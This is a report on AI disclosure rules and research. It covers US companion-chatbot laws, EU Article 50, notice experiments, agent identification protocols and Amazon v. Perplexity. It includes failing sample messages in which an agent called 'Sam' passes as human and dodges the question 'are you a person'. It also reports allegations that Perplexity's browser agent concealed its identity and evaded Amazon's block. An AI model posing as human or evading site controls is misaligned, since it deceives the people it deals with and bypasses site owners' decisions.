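Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all of them require a notice that the user is dealing with an AI, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws differ on when the notice is required. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), contrasts California and Oregon, where the duty depends on what a reasonable person would believe, with Washington, where it always applies. New York's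 rule is similar to Washington's but sets the same three-hour interval between notices for all ages, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) instead considers the effect on people's decisions.

| Rule | When a notice is due | Repetition | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 50(1)** | Always, unless the AI is obvious | In riskier contexts | Child-friendly wording; reminders likely |
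| **California, companion chatbots** | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot human | No set interval | Periodic notices from July 2027 |
| **Oregon, companion chatbots** | If a reasonable person would believe she is dealing with a human | No set interval | Always; reminder at least every three hours |
| **Washington, companion chatbots** | Always | At the start and at least every three hours | At least every hour |
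| **New York, companion chatbots** | Always | At the start and every three hours | Same as adults |
| **UK, CMA guidance for businesses** | If dealing with an AI might affect people's decisions | No set interval | No separate rule |

If they had applied to Muse's sale of the keyboard, all of these tests would have required a notice to Usman, who thought Muse was the seller. The tests lead to different results in other cases. Suppose a shop's telephone agent has a natural human voice and only tells callers when the shop closes. A reasonable caller would be misled, but knowing the truth would hardly change her decisions. Or suppose a man has talked to a companion app every evening for a year and has never doubted that it is software. The California and Oregon tests would not require the app to notify him, but Washington law would require it to remind him during long conversations.

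The argument for the reasonable-person test is that it targets deception and spares people notices they do not need. It also gives companies a reason to make their chatbots look less human. However, each company has to judge its own product, and the test protects the average person but not the minority who are easier to mislead. FPF's *The Rest of the West* describes the approach as flexible but less clear about timing. In the EU a similar judgement applies, but notice is the default and the company has to show that it was not needed.

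Washington's rule is much easier to check, because an inspector only has to open the app. It also reflects a different worry. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) describes long, emotionally adaptive conversations that can influence a user's beliefs and feelings. This can happen even if the user knew at the start that she was talking to software. The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice.

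The fixed intervals are hard to apply. FPF asked whether a trip to the bathroom would restart the clock under California's old three-hour rule for minors, and the same question applies to Washington's phrase "continued interaction". FPF also expects some companies to show everyone the hourly notice rather than run two schedules. Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* says the law does not specify the notice's exact content or location.

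The CMA's test connects the notice to its purpose. For example, a customer deciding whether to accept a refund offer may want to know that no person has looked at her complaint. The guidance also warns firms against overstating the role of AI, as a company would if it advertised an AI phone service but had people make the calls. The test's weakness is that a business has to predict how customers would react, and it has little reason to predict accurately if it profits from their mistake.

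The best rule for an agent that writes to strangers is probably a notice every time. It takes one line and avoids arguments about what a hypothetical person would have believed. The case for timed reminders is weaker. They suit a companion app that someone uses all evening, but a reminder every three hours would never appear in a 20-minute job interview.

California has also applied the reasonable-person test to customer service. A 2026 law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may never present a customer service chatbot as human, and if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, they must give notice in the medium of the conversation, so a telephone agent would have to give it aloud. When a customer asks for a person, the business must also make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes during business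 hours, or to offer her an appointment within one business day. This makes the notice more useful, because a customer who learns that she is dealing with software can ask for a person instead.

### Notices that different people can understand

The same disclosure does not inform everyone equally well. A provider whose system may talk to the general public has to consider children, older people and people with disabilities, even if it did not design the product for them. This affects the obviousness test as well as the wording, because the Commission expects an average member of such a mixed audience to be less informed and observant. Many older people would recognise a chatbot at once, so the assumption is blunt, but its only effect on them is that they see an unnecessary line of text.

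**Children.** When the target audience includes children, the Commission wants notices to be short, simple and in an official language of the country. The notices should also be engaging, for example by using pictures or characters, and should give the information gradually so that children remember it.

American laws differ on how much a company must know about a user's age before the rules for minors apply. California's original companion law applied them only if the operator actually knew that a user was a minor. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that some child safety groups considered this weak because companies could easily claim not to know. In Oregon, the operator only needs to have reason to believe that a user is a minor. Washington's rules also cover chatbots directed at minors.

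In September 2026 California replaced its rules for minors with Adam's Law. Operators must now plan either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law requires a notice in language and a format suited to a child, which the operator must reinforce periodically during long conversations (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). It sets no interval, but a child's session ends after an hour by default, so the old three-hour reminder would never have appeared. The old reminder rule ends on 1 January 2027 and the new duty begins on 1 July, so California appears to have no reminder rule for children in between.

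**People with disabilities.** A blind applicant's screen reader cannot read a label that exists only as a picture, and a deaf applicant will miss a spoken notice in a video interview. Plain text at the top of an email solves the first problem, and captions solve the second. Article 50 sets no accessibility standards of its own and relies on existing EU laws for public-sector websites and for certain products and services. Those laws may not cover a private employer's interview software. The Commission nevertheless considers a notice clear only if people with disabilities can access it.

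**Language and literacy.** The Commission tells providers to take account of linguistic and cultural factors and of how familiar people are with AI. If the recruiting agent interviews someone in Polish, an English banner above the chat is a poor notice. Wording matters within one language too. Far more people will understand "A computer program wrote this, not a person" than "This communication was generated utilising agentic AI technology", though the two contain much the same information.

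### The recruiting agent's messages

Suppose the employer is called Harbour Foods and the agent is writing to Niamh Byrne, the applicant in Dublin. Its first email could look like this:

> **Subject: Interview for the warehouse planner job (from an AI system)**
>
> An AI system wrote and sent this email for Harbour Foods.
>
> Dear Ms Byrne,
>
> Thank you for applying to be a warehouse planner. We would like to interview you by text chat, which takes about 20 minutes. The AI system will ask the questions and help us decide whom to shortlist.
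>
> You can choose a time by replying to this email. The AI system will read your reply.
>
> If you would prefer to deal with a person, or need a different kind of interview because of a disability, you can call our recruiter, Claire Nolan, on 01 555 0142.

The notice is in the subject line and again at the top, in text that a screen reader can handle. It names the company behind the agent, as the Commission also asks. Ms Byrne learns who will read her answer before she writes it. The sentence about the shortlist falls under a separate duty to tell people that an AI system helps decide about them, but the guidelines allow a company to combine the two.

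A failing version might be friendlier:

> **Subject: Great news, Niamh!**
>
> Hi Niamh,
>
> I really enjoyed reading your application! I'm Sam, the recruitment assistant at Harbour Foods, and I'd love to find out more about you. When are you free for a quick chat?
>
> Speak soon,
> Sam
>
> *Harbour Foods uses AI in some of its services. See our terms for details.*

The only mention of AI is in the footer, where Ms Byrne can easily miss it, and it does not reveal that an AI wrote this email. "Assistant" could mean a person or an AI, and the name and the claim to have enjoyed her application suggest a person. A watermark she couldn't see would not help.

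The chat interview is a new session, so the agent should identify itself again:

> Hello, Ms Byrne. I am an AI system, not a person, and I am interviewing you for Harbour Foods. I will ask you eight questions about your work experience. You can take your time. You can type "person" at any point to stop and arrange an interview with a person instead.

A label beside the typing field, "You are chatting with an AI system", stays visible until the end. The failing version opens differently:

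> Hi Niamh, Sam here! Lovely to meet you at last. Our interviews run on the latest LLM technology, so this should be quick and easy. To start with, why did you leave your last job?

This message mentions the technology, but Ms Byrne could reasonably take "LLM" for the name of the chat software and Sam for the person using it. A banner that appeared after her first answer would come too late, because she might already have told Sam about an illness she would not have mentioned had she known Sam was an AI. If she asked whether Sam was a real person, the reply "I'm part of the recruitment team" would also fail, because the agent has to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

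## What AI notices do to trust and behaviour

An AI notice can satisfy the law without changing what anyone does, and it can lose a company customers without helping them. Experiments on notices often mix up four possible effects. When Ms Byrne opens an email that begins "An AI system wrote and sent this email for Harbour Foods":

- she may notice the line
- she may understand it, and realise that no person will read her reply
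- she may trust the agent, or Harbour Foods, less
- she may decide better, for instance by keeping an illness to herself or asking for a person.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the notice to be easy to spot and understand. The European Commission justifies the duty to give notice partly as a way to help people make better decisions, but a provider does not have to show that its notice does so. Lower trust helps Ms Byrne only if she would otherwise have trusted the agent too much.

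### Telephone calls

The best-known experiment predates LLM agents. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied tightly scripted sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. They randomly assigned each customer to a human worker or a chatbot. They also randomised whether the chatbot identified itself at the start, after the conversation, after the purchase or never (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, 2019).

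Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they identified themselves at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later reduced the loss, but Article 50 now rules that out. The loss was also smaller among customers with experience of AI, so the effect may well be smaller today. The sales figures don't show whether the customers who declined were better off, because that depends on whether they needed the product.

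A later field experiment, reported by Xu, Dai and Yan in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform in Asia used a chatbot to phone 11,000 drivers and offer them loads. Telling drivers at the start of the call that they were speaking to a chatbot cut the probability of a response by about 11%. The earlier experiment measured purchases rather than responses, and a driver who depends on the platform for work has more reason to stay on the line than a customer who receives a cold call.

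The researchers also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words such as "um". These raised the response probability by 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and the probability that a driver meant to accept an order by 10.1%. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* reports a similar gain with and without disclosure, and presents this as a way for companies to be honest and still do well. But a voice that hesitates like a person may lead some drivers to forget or doubt the disclosure they heard ten seconds earlier, and response rates cannot distinguish them from drivers who knew they were talking to software and didn't mind.

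Evidence on telephone agents built on language models is still limited. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment on automated service calls in which some callers hear an extra sentence explaining why the company uses AI. The experiment measures immediate hang-ups and transfers to human staff.

### Written messages and chat

Notices have had far less effect on whether people find an argument convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that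 effect, although 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

That experiment used a single written message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a live conversation in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies, and randomly varied the notice:

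| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A card before the chat and a constant banner: this is an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI notice told participants almost nothing new, because between 98% and 99% of every group, including the one without a notice, knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw the notice, 97.8% remembered it, so it did not fail because people overlooked it. The card that disclosed the chatbot's aim did give them new information, and it roughly halved the shift. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar pattern for social media posts, where labels about a post's AI origin had little effect on whether people meant to engage with it, and labels about its potential to mislead did more to discourage sharing.

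A smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean a better decision, since the chatbot was told to argue with facts and evidence and some participants may have resisted a good argument.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the quality of decisions. In the study, 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. A banner that stayed on screen and read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any of the measures. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, reduced moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. It did not reliably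 make people less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship.

That warning failed while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's succeeded, plausibly because "may agree with you" is general, whereas their card named the exact position the chatbot would push. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not think a generic warning applies to them.

The telephone and chat results are compatible. Someone who receives a cold call may not know that the caller is software, and can hang up. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew they were chatting with software, and they had to complete two rounds of chat before moving on. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot show whether a notice would have kept people from engaging at all. Together, the experiments suggest that an AI notice mainly affects whether people enter a conversation and has little effect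 on what they take from it. A job applicant has less freedom than either group, because leaving the conversation may mean giving up the job.

### Whether honest companies lose out

Companies can object that a disclosure rule punishes the honest. A firm whose agent identifies itself loses sales, while a rival whose agent does not identify itself keeps them. The telephone experiments support this, and so does research on people who admit to using AI in their work. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total and found a loss of trust in each. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples:

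- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed the use of AI.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the loss of trust. These experiments measured trust in the people and firms that use AI, so they are more relevant to Harbour Foods' reputation than to how much applicants rely on its agent. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss to three impressions: that the work departs from normal practice, that the person is less committed to it, and that it no longer reflects their own judgement. Its example is a personnel manager who admits that ChatGPT helped her shortlist candidates.

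The penalty varies widely. In advertising, MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports a 2.23 percentage point drop in click-through rates, with a larger effect for handmade products. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the plain AI notice did not lower people's opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot. Their opinion fell only when they learned what the campaign had told the chatbot to do.

Supporters of disclosure rules reply that a universal duty removes the rival's advantage, because every competitor has to give the same notice. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises one experiment that supports them, in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles and attributed them either to AI or to a human. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people thought they were looking at a mixture of both, and no profile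 looked suspicious by comparison when all of them came from an AI.

Other findings weaken the reply. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary, so a duty to disclose spreads the loss of trust among firms that use AI but doesn't remove it. Competitors that employ people would still gain, though customers who prefer to deal with people may think that is fair.

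A disclosure duty that only some firms obey could make matters worse. Research on warnings for disputed content has found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, and explaining the labelling policy does not remove the effect. By analogy, people who are used to agents identifying themselves may more readily mistake an unlabelled one for a human. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes how a Brisbane radio host took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had phoned her about property, was software.

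The threat of exposure gives firms a reason to disclose. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the use of AI. But if disclosure lowered trust in a firm by 16 points and exposure lowered it by 24, a firm that cared only about trust would still do better to conceal its use of AI as long as the chance of exposure was below two thirds. That chance is probably much lower on a short sales call. The universal duty to disclose therefore protects honest firms only if authorities find and fine enough of the firms that conceal.

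### Reminders in companion chatbots

Supporters of the timed reminders in some US companion chatbot laws worry that people who come to see a chatbot as human-like will let it affect their lives more, and that heavy use harms users.

Some evidence supports both worries. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. How human-like the chatbot seemed partly explained how much the chats affected people's relationships with others. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year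 later. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have less contact with people and lower well-being. But the study did not assign people to use the app, so some may have turned to it because their lives were already getting worse. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants, detected no significant effect of voice, text or type of conversation on loneliness or dependence.

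None of these studies tested a reminder. Even if heavy use harms people, reminding them that they are talking to an AI may not reduce that harm.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a 2026 opinion paper that reminding users that a companion chatbot is not human could deepen the attachment the reminder is meant to weaken. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning. Users already know that the chatbot is not human, and many confide in it because software will not judge or tease them. Confiding then strengthens their attachment. A reminder could also make isolated people feel more alone, by pointing out that their only source of support is not a person. The researchers warn that in the most extreme cases it could encourage suicidal thoughts, and they mention a young person whose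 final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality.

Their first premise fits the 98–99% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants who knew they were talking to an AI, although those people had one short chat, not a year-long attachment. Much less evidence supports the predicted harm. In the closest experiment, by Ibrahim and colleagues, a constant banner did not detectably change how understood and cared for people felt, but the study tested only one conversation and did not select participants for loneliness.

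No trial seems to have tested repeated reminders over weeks, and Laestadius calls research on how to deliver them "a critical research priority". A useful trial would randomly assign users of companion apps to get a notice at the start only, a reminder every three hours, or reminders that pause during distressed conversations, and then measure loneliness, dependence and time spent in the app. Until someone runs such a trial, we won't know whether fixed reminders help, and they may harm the loneliest users. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a milder approach in which the chatbot discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks, but doesn't otherwise interrupt role-play.

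People who see a notice often may stop noticing it, an effect called banner blindness. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list this as a limitation they did not test. Their participants saw the card once and had to look at it for at least ten seconds. A customer reading her fortieth email from an agent has seen the notice many times and can skip it, so the 97.8% recall rate is weak evidence of what she would remember. A company with regular customers could ask them the study's question about the notice after the first, tenth and fortieth message.

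### How to test a notice

Harbour Foods can test its notice on its 1,000 applicants by comparing two lawful versions, since it should not send anyone a version without a notice. Version A is the line in the current email. Version B adds a reason, as in Grabe and Lübke's telephone experiment: "This allows us to interview everyone who applied." The software randomly assigns each applicant to a version.

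After the interview, a short anonymous survey that doesn't affect the ranking tests comprehension by asking, "Who or what wrote the messages you received?" The options are a person, a person using software, an AI system on its own, and "don't know". This works better than asking whether people saw a notice, because 29.5% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants who had no notice remembered one. To check whether people noticed the notice, the survey can ask for a detail that appears only there, such as how to reach a human.

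Harbour Foods should also count how many people in each group abandon the interview, since a notice will look more effective than it is if it drives confused people away. Whether a notice improves people's decisions is harder to measure, and it would be wrong to trick real applicants to find out. The company could instead pay volunteers to take a mock interview in which the agent misstates the working hours given in the advert, and compare how many query the error under each version of the notice.

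How many people does the test need? If a share *p*₁ answers correctly with version A and the company hopes for *p*₂ with version B, the number required for each version is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 assumes the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists and 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a rise from 80% to 90%, the company needs 197 people per version. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes 903 per version, which is more than it has. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 per version to be able to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations.

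The overall result can hide a group that doesn't understand the notice, so the company should also break the answers down by age, language and disability. The table assumes that 80% understand version A, that everyone answers the survey and that each group splits evenly. The numbers for language and disability are invented.

| Group | People per version | Smallest rise the test can reliably detect |
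|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 500 | About 7 percentage points |
| 400 applicants over fifty | 200 | About 10 points |
| 150 who speak another first language | 75 | About 15 points |
| 60 with a disability | 30 | None; even a rise to 100% would need about 32 |

Harbour Foods will therefore learn almost nothing from the test about which version suits disabled applicants better. It could pool results from several rounds of hiring, or watch ten people who use screen readers go through the interview, which would probably reveal more. Disability is sensitive data under the GDPR, so the question should be optional and the answers should stay out of the applicants' files.

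The company should choose which groups to compare before it sees the results. If it compares the versions in ten groups where no real difference exists, it has about a 40% chance of wrongly finding a difference in at least one, assuming the comparisons are independent. Besides comparing versions A and B, it needs a minimum standard for each group, such as 90% correct answers. If 12 of the 30 disabled applicants who received version B thought a person was interviewing them, the notice needs fixing, whichever version did better overall.

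## Showing whom an agent acts for

Ms Byrne learns from an AI notice that software is writing to her, but not whose software it is. If the only notice in the email had been "An AI system wrote and sent this email", the email could have come from Harbour Foods or from a fraudster who wanted her bank details. Anyone who deals with an agent may want to know that it is an agent, which company's product it is and whom it acts for. Usman knew he was buying Robb's keyboard, but not that software was selling it. Similarly, a shop knows the name of a logged-in customer, but may not know that an agent is doing her shopping.

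### What the European Commission asks for

Under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are ...". The Commission wants people to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. The "person" can be a company. Claire Nolan, the recruiter, instructs the recruiting agent on behalf of Harbour Foods, so applicants need the company's name. If the agent hands the interviews to another firm's agent, applicants need that agent to name Harbour Foods too.

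A provider may not be able to foresee whom its agent will contact. A personal agent planning a birthday party, for example, may write to a baker, a neighbour and the caretaker of a hall. The provider can still show whom the agent acts for by having the email tool take the account holder's name from their profile and add it to each message along with the AI notice.

### Whether Article 50(1) supports this

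The article itself requires only the AI notice and does not mention the person the system acts for. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so it is uncertain whether an authority could fine a provider whose agent says it is an AI but not whom it acts for.

The argument for a fine relies on the article's purpose, which includes reducing impersonation. An AI label without a name does little to reduce impersonation, and the Court of Justice often interprets provisions in light of their purpose.

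The article's wording suggests otherwise, and so does the Commission's paragraph on what the notice must say, which covers only the fact that the person is dealing with an AI. The exception for obvious cases also supports the narrower reading. A telephone agent with a robotic voice might be so plainly an AI that its provider owes no notice, yet the person who answers would still not know who was calling. Legislators who wanted the article to cover the caller's identity are unlikely to have let a robotic voice remove that duty too. A fine also needs a clear legal basis, which is another reason not to read the article as covering identity.

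The arguments from the wording are stronger. Naming the person is probably a recommendation that authorities could not enforce by itself. A cautious provider will still follow it, because the Commission wrote the guidelines to help those authorities apply the Act.

This uncertainty mainly concerns agents that act for private individuals, because other EU laws already require companies to identify themselves. Under the GDPR, a company that collects personal data from someone has to tell that person who it is, so Harbour Foods must identify itself to applicants whatever Article 50(1) means.

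Article 50(1) protects only natural persons, so an agent that browses an online shop and fills a basket need not identify itself unless it also deals with a human, for example by messaging a seller. Website owners therefore have to rely on technical signals and their own terms of use.

### How a website can recognise an agent

Every request that a browser sends to a website includes a user-agent string, a line of text that normally gives the browser's name and version. An agent's developer can easily add the agent's name to this string. But nobody checks the text, so a malicious program can copy the string of a well-known agent, and an agent can use the string of an ordinary browser.

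A visitor's internet address is harder to fake, because the site sends its reply there. The provider publishes the address ranges its agents use, and the site checks whether the visitor's address is in them. This can work for Muse, which runs on computers in Meta's cloud. It does not work for an agent that runs on the user's own computer, because its requests come from her home connection. Published ranges also go out of date. Meunier (2025), in *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots*, argues that both methods have significant security limitations and are hard to manage at scale.

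He proposes that providers sign every request cryptographically. The current version is a draft from September 2026 for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. As Meunier and Major (2026) describe it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the site can find the provider's key from the request itself. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The provider creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
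2. When the agent is about to request a page, its software assembles a short text. This usually contains the name of the site, the address of the key directory, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. The software uses the private key to compute a signature for that text. It attaches the signature to the request, along with a line called Signature-Agent that points to the directory.
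4. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed details or used a different private key.

Because the signature includes the site's name, a dishonest shop cannot copy it to pose as the agent at another shop, which would see the wrong name. The signature's expiry time limits how long a thief could reuse it at the same shop.

A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's private key signed the request. It does not show whom the agent works for or whether the agent will behave well. Signing is also awkward for agents that run on users' own computers. If the provider put its private key into every copy of the agent, somebody would soon extract it, so the provider would have to sign requests on its own servers or give each copy a short-lived key instead.

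*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) adds a file in which an agent's operator publishes its identity, its purpose, its keys and how many requests to expect. A shop could use the file to admit shopping agents and refuse programs that copy its entire catalogue.

### Proving that someone gave the agent authority

Researchers had proposed broader schemes before these drafts. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues recommended identifiers that would let people and services tell which agent they were dealing with, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model. Someone who met the instance could look up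 its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. If one customer's agent sent Ms Nolan 300 emails, she could block that agent and still accept messages from other users of the same product.

The researchers consider IDs most justified for agents that make financial transactions or contact real people. IDs would not make every agent traceable, because someone who runs an agent on their own hardware can leave the ID out. Services could still refuse agents without IDs, which would give people who use agents a reason to adopt them.

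Tobin South and colleagues concentrate on the link between the agent and the person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. It uses three digital tokens:

- a user token, in which an identity service confirms who the person is
- an agent token, which describes the agent
- a delegation token, which links the two and sets out what the agent may do.

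Suppose Ms Byrne signs in to an identity service and authorises her agent to arrange interviews with Harbour Foods until the end of the month. The agent attaches the resulting delegation token to its messages, and Harbour Foods' software checks who issued it, whether it has expired and what it permits. If the agent tried to accept a job offer, the software would refuse, because the token covers only interviews. Ms Byrne could also revoke the token.

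The scheme works only if the employer's software can read the tokens and trusts the service that issued them. Someone also has to turn an instruction like "sort out my interviews" into precise permissions. South and colleagues propose that software translate such instructions into rules that people can audit. A mistake in the translation could give the agent more authority than its user intended, so she should see the rules before approving them.

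The European Commission suggests digital identity wallets for a similar purpose. The EU Digital Identity Wallet is an app that member states must offer, and the Commission has proposed a version for businesses. A wallet can hold signed statements about an agent's identity and authority. Harbour Foods could store a statement that authorises the recruiting agent to interview applicants, and Ms Byrne could check it before answering. In the guidelines, the Commission presents wallets as one option and asks for verifiable disclosure only as far as feasible.

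| Method | What the recipient learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name that the software gives | Anyone can copy it or leave it out |
| Published addresses | Whose computers sent the request | Useless for agents on users' own computers |
| Signed request | Which provider's key signed it | Does not identify the person represented |
| Delegation token | Who authorised the agent, and for what | The recipient must support it and trust the issuer |
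| Identity wallet | The signed facts that the holder chooses to show | The recipient must accept wallets |

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on unidentified agents concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon.

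Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store. According to Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the core of the dispute is Perplexity's choice not to use a user-agent string that would have revealed an active agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon alleges in its complaint that it set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity within 24 hours released a version that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

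Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon argues that agents act inside customers' password-protected accounts and must identify themselves so that it can protect those customers. It also argues that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick, in a passage quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and, according to Customer Experience Dive, accused Amazon of not believing in people's right to have an assistant act for them.

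In March 2026 the district court called the case close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a case is decided. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

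The central issue in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that its own machines never entered them, and compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant works autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's.

On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction against Perplexity. The hacking law applies to a person who gains access without authorisation, and the judges held that the user is the one who gains access, using the Assistant as a tool. They feared that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity, and they found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

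The ruling does not give agents a right to hide, since Judge Smith limited it to the facts before the court, left other claims open and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the ruling as applying only to agents that run on a shopper's own machine. When Muse visits a shop, a computer in Meta's cloud makes the request, so a court could reach a different conclusion.

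Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive" agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, to which the case had returned. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. If the accusation concerns which computers contact Amazon, it challenges the fact on which Perplexity won.

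The turn to contract law also affects shoppers, because Amazon's customers, unlike Perplexity's engineers, click to accept its conditions of use. A customer whose agent conceals itself may therefore be the one who breaks those conditions, even if she doesn't know how the agent presents itself to Amazon.

### Blocking and overcharging

A large shop can use honest labels to shut out its rivals' agents, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to label its own. In August 2025 Amazon had added AI bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to its robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors a site wants to keep out. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that Amazon was developing competing tools at the time. One of them, Buy For Me, buys goods from other companies' websites.

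Agents that conceal their identity can be blocked too. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords, and had declined to remove Amazon from the product. According to Constantin, Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps and argues that businesses should be free to decide whether to take part. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

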